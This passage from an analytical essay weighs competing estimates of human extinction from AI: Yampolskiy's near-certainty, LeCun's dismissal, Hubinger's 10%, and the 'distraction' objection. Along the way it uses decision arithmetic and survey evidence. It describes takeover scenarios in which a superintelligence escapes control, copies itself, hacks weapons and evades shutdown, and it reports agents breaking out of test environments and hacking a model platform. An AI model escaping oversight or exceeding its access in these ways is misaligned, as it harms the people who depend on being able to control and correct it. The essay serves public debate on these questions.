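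### Probabilities too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probability estimate in the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

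Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory describes how technology and governments will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor say that without these, probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it almost no chance.

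Track records can't settle the question either, because overestimating rare events hardly worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate remote dangers ten-thousandfold without it showing in their track record.

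Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such risk estimates. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore think only those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. They favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

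A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A government that rejects the $5,000 precaution is also acting as though the risk were below 0.5%, even if it refuses to give an estimate.

Uncertainty about a probability doesn't make it small. Suppose an official thinks the risk is either 0.01% or 10% and can't tell which. If she weights them equally, her overall estimate is about 5%, ten times the break-even point. To reject the precaution, she would have to be about 95% sure of the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the 10% doesn't deserve equal weight just because somebody said it. Their example is a person who announces, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years.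 That is a fair answer, but it means the official has to examine the reasons behind each estimate.

The objection is therefore strongest as a claim about what governments may force people to do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so their argument gives a company no reason to ignore its own staff's estimates. The objection also gives both sides a reason to start with cheap precautions. A precaution that removes a tenth of the risk for $500 per person breaks even if the risk is 0.05%, so people who put the risk at 0.1%, 1% or 20% can all support it.

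### Whether people act on their credence

People's actions can show whether they believe the risk estimates they give. Investors, for example, stake large sums on what they expect to happen. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction would save less, because they would expect either to be rich soon anyway or not to live to use their savings. Borrowers would then have to offer higher inflation-adjusted interest rates to attract lenders. When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, these rates were low for loans of 30 to 50 years. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many people thought, or investors were badly underestimating it.

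Low interest rates are better evidence about expected growth than about fear of extinction. Expecting explosive growth, which Chow and colleagues define as more than 30% a year, would push rates up enormously, while a moderate fear of extinction would barely move them. A lender who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years sees a risk of roughly 1% a year that nobody will be alive to repay her, so she needs only about one extra percentage point of interest. If she gives it a 20% chance by 2100, spread evenly, she needs about 0.3 points.

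Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released AI models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But Andrews and Farboodi can't tell whether investors had become less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about limitless wealth, because either change would affect bonds in the same way. The result could also be wrong if other important news tended to arrive around the same dates.

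Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brought new medicines, for example, people might save up for them instead of spending now. And even a perfect reading of the market would reveal only what investors believe, which could be wrong.

A person who fears extinction can still sensibly pay into a pension. If she puts the risk at 10% within ten years, she has a 90% chance of surviving the decade and will want the money. Critics sometimes ask why such people save, but the question is a serious challenge only to someone who says that doom is nearly certain and close. People who play down the risk can also act inconsistently with what they say. Suppose an executive calls the risk of catastrophe negligible but lobbies hard for a law that would limit his company's liability for mass deaths. If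 he believed the risk was negligible, he would see little value in the law.

Executives who build AI while saying it might kill everyone also look inconsistent. Jones told Gilson that they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each executive expects the other companies to race whatever his own does, and thinks his own may be safer. An executive who sincerely believes this should welcome a rule that slows every company equally. If he opposes every such rule, his opposition needs another explanation, such as a belief that the rules would fail.

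Inconsistent conduct is evidence that someone doesn't believe a claim, or hasn't thought it through, but not that the claim is false.

### Whether people sound surer than they are

Readers can also compare a speaker's public statements with the speaker's own estimate of the risk. A 1% chance of fire is reason enough to tell people to leave a building, but not to tell them it is on fire. Likewise, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% can consistently call for emergency laws, but if she tells an audience that AI will kill them all, she is stating as fact something she thinks is 90% likely not to happen. A sceptic who privately puts the risk at 2% but says "there is no danger" makes the same mistake in the other direction.

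Leaving out a forecast's conditions can exaggerate it too. Listeners should check the speaker's own words, though, because editors usually write the headlines.

It is more honest, and probably safer for a speaker's reputation, to say that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is an emergency than to say "we will all die." Some campaigners might defend the exaggeration by pointing to probability neglect, arguing that if audiences treat 10% as zero, only "we will all die" will make them respond as a 10% risk deserves. This may work once. But listeners who learn that a speaker says the same thing at 10% and at 90% can no longer tell which she means, and they will have less reason to believe her when the danger is greater.

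### Alarmist and complacent responses

Every precaution has a break-even credence, the probability of danger above which it is worth taking. Demanding a precaution is **alarmist** if its break-even credence is higher than any the evidence supports, and refusing one is **complacent** if its break-even credence is lower than any the evidence supports. A public statement is alarmist if it makes the danger sound more likely than the speaker thinks it is, and complacent if it makes the danger sound less likely.

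Suppose the evidence supports any risk estimate from 0.1% to 20%, and each of these precautions would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Cost per person | Breaks even at | Fair description |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.05% | Refusing it is complacent |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | Neither label fits people who support it or people who oppose it |
| $250,000 | 25% | Demanding it is alarmist |

People who disagree about the $5,000 precaution may still take positions that don't fit their own risk estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% but demands the precaution, or at 20% but refuses it, needs to give a further reason, such as a different view of what it would cost or how well it would work.

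## Four positions put through the tests

Field places Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's estimate of effectively zero at opposite ends of the disagreement among AI experts. Hubinger's "more than 10%" falls between them. A fourth position is that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

### Near-certain catastrophe

Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it." He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The superintelligence would have to run forever without a serious mistake, however capable it became and whoever tried to hack it, and no complex software has done that. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but would allow narrow tools, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold.

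This is a serious argument. Ordinary software fails often and people repair it afterwards, but they might not get the chance if the failing system were far more capable than they are. Nobody has demonstrated a way to control such a system.

Yampolskiy's number is much weaker than his argument. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gives his figure as 99.9% within a century. In an interview for Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host put it at 99.99% and he replied, "Keep adding nines." The chance of survival is 0.1% on the first figure and 0.01% on the second, a tenfold difference. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the figure stands for the impossibility of control and that the nines don't measure anything. He is therefore defending the conditional claim that superintelligence would be uncontrollable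 if anyone built it, but the IBTimes UK headline omits the condition.

He explained that he adds a nine to his estimate whenever he meets someone who expects doom for reasons independent of his own. That would be right if the reasons were separate routes to extinction, since two independent routes with a 90% chance each would leave only a 1% chance of survival. But if every route requires someone to build superintelligence, and there is a 5% chance that nobody will this century, the total cannot exceed 95%, however many routes there are.

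The comparison with perpetual motion is also weaker than it seems. Any constant yearly risk makes failure nearly certain over a long enough period. A system with a 0.01% yearly chance of a fatal failure isn't perfectly safe, but its risk over a century is only about 1%. For that risk to reach 99%, the yearly chance would have to be about 4.5%. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", not "100% Safe AI". That leaves open whether the yearly risk would be nearer 4.5% or 0.01%.

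Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict what a greater mind would do. If so, it is hard to be 99% sure that such a mind would kill everyone. His defenders could reply that humans survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so most things an indifferent superintelligence might do to the planet would be deadly. That may be true, but it needs its own defense. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that causing human extinction wouldn't be easy even for AI.

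Nobody can score the conditional claim until someone builds superintelligence, but Yampolskiy has a record on an earlier step. He says that he and his colleagues published a warning in 2012 that AI would escape from confinement, and that this year's break-ins show their predictions were "spot on". The break-ins support him, but many people who put the risk at 10% also expected them, so the break-ins are very weak evidence for 99% over 10%. He passes one test of open-mindedness by saying that a working method of control or a flaw in his proofs would prove him wrong.

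People who reject Yampolskiy's 99% risk estimate still have to answer his argument for a ban, which doesn't depend on that number. In Bostrom's simplest model, if superintelligence would add 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, never building it is better only if the risk is above 33%. But Yampolskiy says that narrow tools could provide most of the benefits. If they provided 15 of the 20 years, people would have 55 years left without superintelligence and 60 with it. An effective ban would then be worthwhile at any risk above about 8%, since (1 − 0.083) × 60 is about 55.

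"Alarmist" fairly describes the claim that AI has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone within a century. It doesn't fit the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, or the conclusion that nobody should build one until someone learns how to control it.

### Negligible risk

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argues that current AI isn't clever enough to control people and that, because AI improves gradually and in many fields, no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He said that with proper safety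 standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

He also has a proposal for making advanced systems safe. He told Time (*Yann LeCun*) that engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it can't produce any output that breaks its guardrails.

The best detailed case for this side is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers. It points out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would know this, so it would have reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, but robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. People could stop at each step towards such an economy, or towards giving AI control of weapons.

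They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. About 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died out were surely cleverer than plants. This is a good reply to the concerned forecasters who started from the extinctions that humans caused. But it also shows that one form of life can destroy others as a side effect, without competing with or hunting them.

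In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the checkpoints argument step by step because they thought sceptics' arguments had received too little academic attention. They find it weak, and argue that once a superintelligence existed, it could make money, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, but intelligence alone doesn't provide physical infrastructure such as a chip factory.

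Their objection to the earlier checkpoints is stronger. People would have to recognize a dangerous system before building it, then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that employs one of Swoboda's coauthors, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Yampolskiy himself finds it promising that, since then, the US government has banned a few models and, he thinks, at least two labs have briefly stopped their most advanced research.

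LeCun's position fails the first test, because "not worried at all" has no date or probability. It also can't rest on AI remaining weak, because Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thought human-level AI possible within 5 to 10 years, though probably not with today's kind of language model. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and previous technological revolutions. This puts AI in the same reference class as those revolutions, and the two sides disagree about whether it belongs there.

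LeCun's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the safe design. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that systems should be safe by design and "not by fine-tuning", which is how developers control language models, so his guarantee doesn't cover the systems that the leading companies are building now. In the Time interview, he called safety a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet. Hubinger says much the same about his own company but draws the opposite conclusion. LeCun also compared AI to aviation. Flying became safe through trial and error, which nobody could use to prevent extinction, and Time's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process.

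In July, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what they had been asked to do, that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may be right on every point, but a forecast depends on whether people will actually prevent them. Most plane crashes are preventable too, and that wouldn't be evidence that an airline with several crashes in one summer was safe.

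"Complacent" fairly describes the claim that there is nothing to worry about, but not LeCun's work on safer designs or his support for safety standards. "Denial" doesn't fit at all, because he accepts that the incidents happened and the larger question isn't settled.

### How sure anyone could be

Someone who puts the risk at 99.9% and someone who puts it at 0.1% both have to allow for a mistake in their own reasoning. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that their main argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk is 20%.

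| If the main argument is right | Overall estimate | Largest chance of error that allows the original figure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95.9% | About 1 in 800 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | About 1 in 200 |

(The last column assumes that the argument, if right, makes catastrophe completely certain or completely impossible.)

The same small doubt lowers the first person's estimate by four percentage points and makes the second person's eleven times larger. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong. Given that disagreement, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that their own argument has less than a 1 in 200 chance of being mistaken.

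Some evidence could justify such confidence, but nobody has it yet. We are nearly certain that perpetual motion machines are impossible because a physical theory that rules them out has survived more than a century of experiments. A theory of AI that had passed comparable tests could support 99.9%. An estimate of 0.1% would be reasonable if engineers had demonstrated a method of control on very capable systems and every developer used it, or if some physical limit stopped AI from doing that much damage.

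The low figure is still somewhat easier to reach, because extinction requires several things to happen. If building superintelligence, losing control of it and everyone dying as a result each had a 10% chance, given the earlier steps, their combined probability would be 0.1%. For a combined probability of 99.9%, each would need a chance of about 99.97%. A short deadline also helps the sceptic. The full title of Marcus's essay denies only that AI will kill all humans "by 2030", which is much easier to defend than denying that it ever will.

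Both positions depend on whether people can control AI. Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Evidence about whether capable systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, or resist correction, should therefore change views on both sides.

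Their descriptions of each other should not change anyone's view of the risk. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded" and that believers in effective altruism at AI companies suffer from "paranoia". Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that people who call themselves optimists are really saying "I have a strong bias". Neither offered evidence that his opponents' estimates are wrong because of the fault he described.

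### More than one chance in ten

Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he also considers current models low-risk. These views are consistent because he thinks the danger comes from much more capable systems that companies may soon build without knowing how to align them.

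The claim has an outcome and a date, so it passes most of the first test, but retelling has already made it less clear. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* could mean a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does. "More than 10%" could also mean 11% or 60%, and people who hold those two estimates should support quite different policies.

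Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets the estimate beside similar-sounding ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction by AI at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". But these people may not be forecasting the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The three forecasters have also heard many of the same arguments, so their estimates aren't independent.

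Ordinary-looking assumptions can produce Hubinger's figure. A 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it then escapes control, and a 45% chance that it then kills everyone before the decade ends give a combined probability of 10.8%. Estimates of 30%, 20% and 20% would give 1.2%, and nobody could easily show that either set is unreasonable. The third estimate is the hardest to defend over such a short period, because of the dependence on human labor that Richards and colleagues describe.

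Hubinger's estimate is high compared with the best recent survey. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives at least twice that probability to a worse outcome in less than half the time. The panel answered before this summer's break-ins became public, and a median doesn't measure accuracy, but he needs reasons that most of those experts either didn't have or didn't accept.

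Axios reports that many people dismissed his post as a public relations blunder, or as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Anthropic's interests don't affect whether his argument is sound, and admitting that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence is a strange way to market the company.

Years without a disaster would be weak evidence against him, especially the next few, because he considers today's models low-risk. His view of current models is easier to check. If one of them caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, he would have underestimated their risk. He also ties his estimate to the lack of a plan, so a convincing plan should lower it.

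None of the critical labels fits this position. Hubinger's estimate is uncertain and may well be several times too high, but careful people can reach it from the available evidence, and he states it as a chance. "Doomer" fits only as a rough name for people with high estimates. People who share his view should worry instead about being "complacent". At a 10% risk and $10 million per life, removing a tenth of the danger is worth $100,000 per person. A company whose leaders believed that figure but refused much cheaper precautions would be acting complacently.

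### Extinction talk as a distraction

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Marcus writes that constant focus on the end of the world has made the real harms worse. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan takes a milder view. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he says he doesn't mind people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but that such talk becomes "very, very harmful" when it is the dominant discourse.

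Richards and colleagues give the strongest version of this argument. They object to making extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they accept that it is "not an impossibility" and don't want research on existential risk to stop. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Some measures against extinction could also hinder other policy goals. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might make it harder to keep the industry transparent or prevent monopolies.

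Some speakers do ask audiences to switch priorities. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy described arguing at a climate conference that AI would cause a catastrophe within two or three years, while climate change might take a hundred.

This position includes no probability of extinction, so the tests for numbers and calibration can't be applied to it. Its central claim is about cause and effect, which researchers can test directly. Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

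Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

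The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of present harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (unclear) |
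| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

("Unclear" means that the effect could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of things they tested.)

Only one of these results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less. The larger third experiment didn't replicate this, but it included nobody from the UK, so the result for British participants remains unchecked. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

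In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concludes that people who discuss distant dangers don't "automatically" pay less attention to present ones. The evidence supports that careful wording. But participants read five headlines and answered straight away, so the evidence doesn't show what happens after months of coverage like this autumn's. People can also rate two problems as serious but have time or money for only one.

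Above all, the experiments didn't measure the attention of policymakers, funders or journalists, which is Richards and colleagues' main worry. A senator's staff may drop a privacy bill to work on superintelligence even if voters care about both. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of this up to 2024. They cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics, continued funding for groups that work on it, and the decisions of California's governor, who signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. But we can't tell from these examples how many more laws and grants there would have been without the talk of extinction. Researchers could learn more by counting bills, grants and news stories about present harms before and after September 2026, and comparing places where Coxon's warning received a lot of coverage with places where it received little.

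It is also unclear how much public energy talk of extinction attracts. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages centered on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilization. They recommend a different emphasis to build public support for effective AI regulation, so a campaigner who fears extinction could follow their advice.

Even if talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, it might be worth it. Moving a tenth of AI regulators from privacy to superintelligence would be a waste if the risk of extinction were one in a billion, but probably justified if it were 10%. So anyone who objects to extinction talk as a distraction has to take a position on the probability, which Ball and Lennard try to avoid. Richards and colleagues do address it when they compare AI to asteroids, on which governments spend relatively little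 because a large strike is so unlikely. But astronomers have measured the asteroid risk and found it tiny, while the size of the AI risk is still disputed.

"Denial" is the wrong label for this position, since a person could hold it and still agree with Hubinger's estimate. "Complacent" would fit only someone who used the distraction argument to reject easy precautions that make sense even if the risk is small. The argument's claim about the public's concern has failed the best test so far. Its claim about governments and funders is plausible but unproven, and people who state it as established fact are overconfident.
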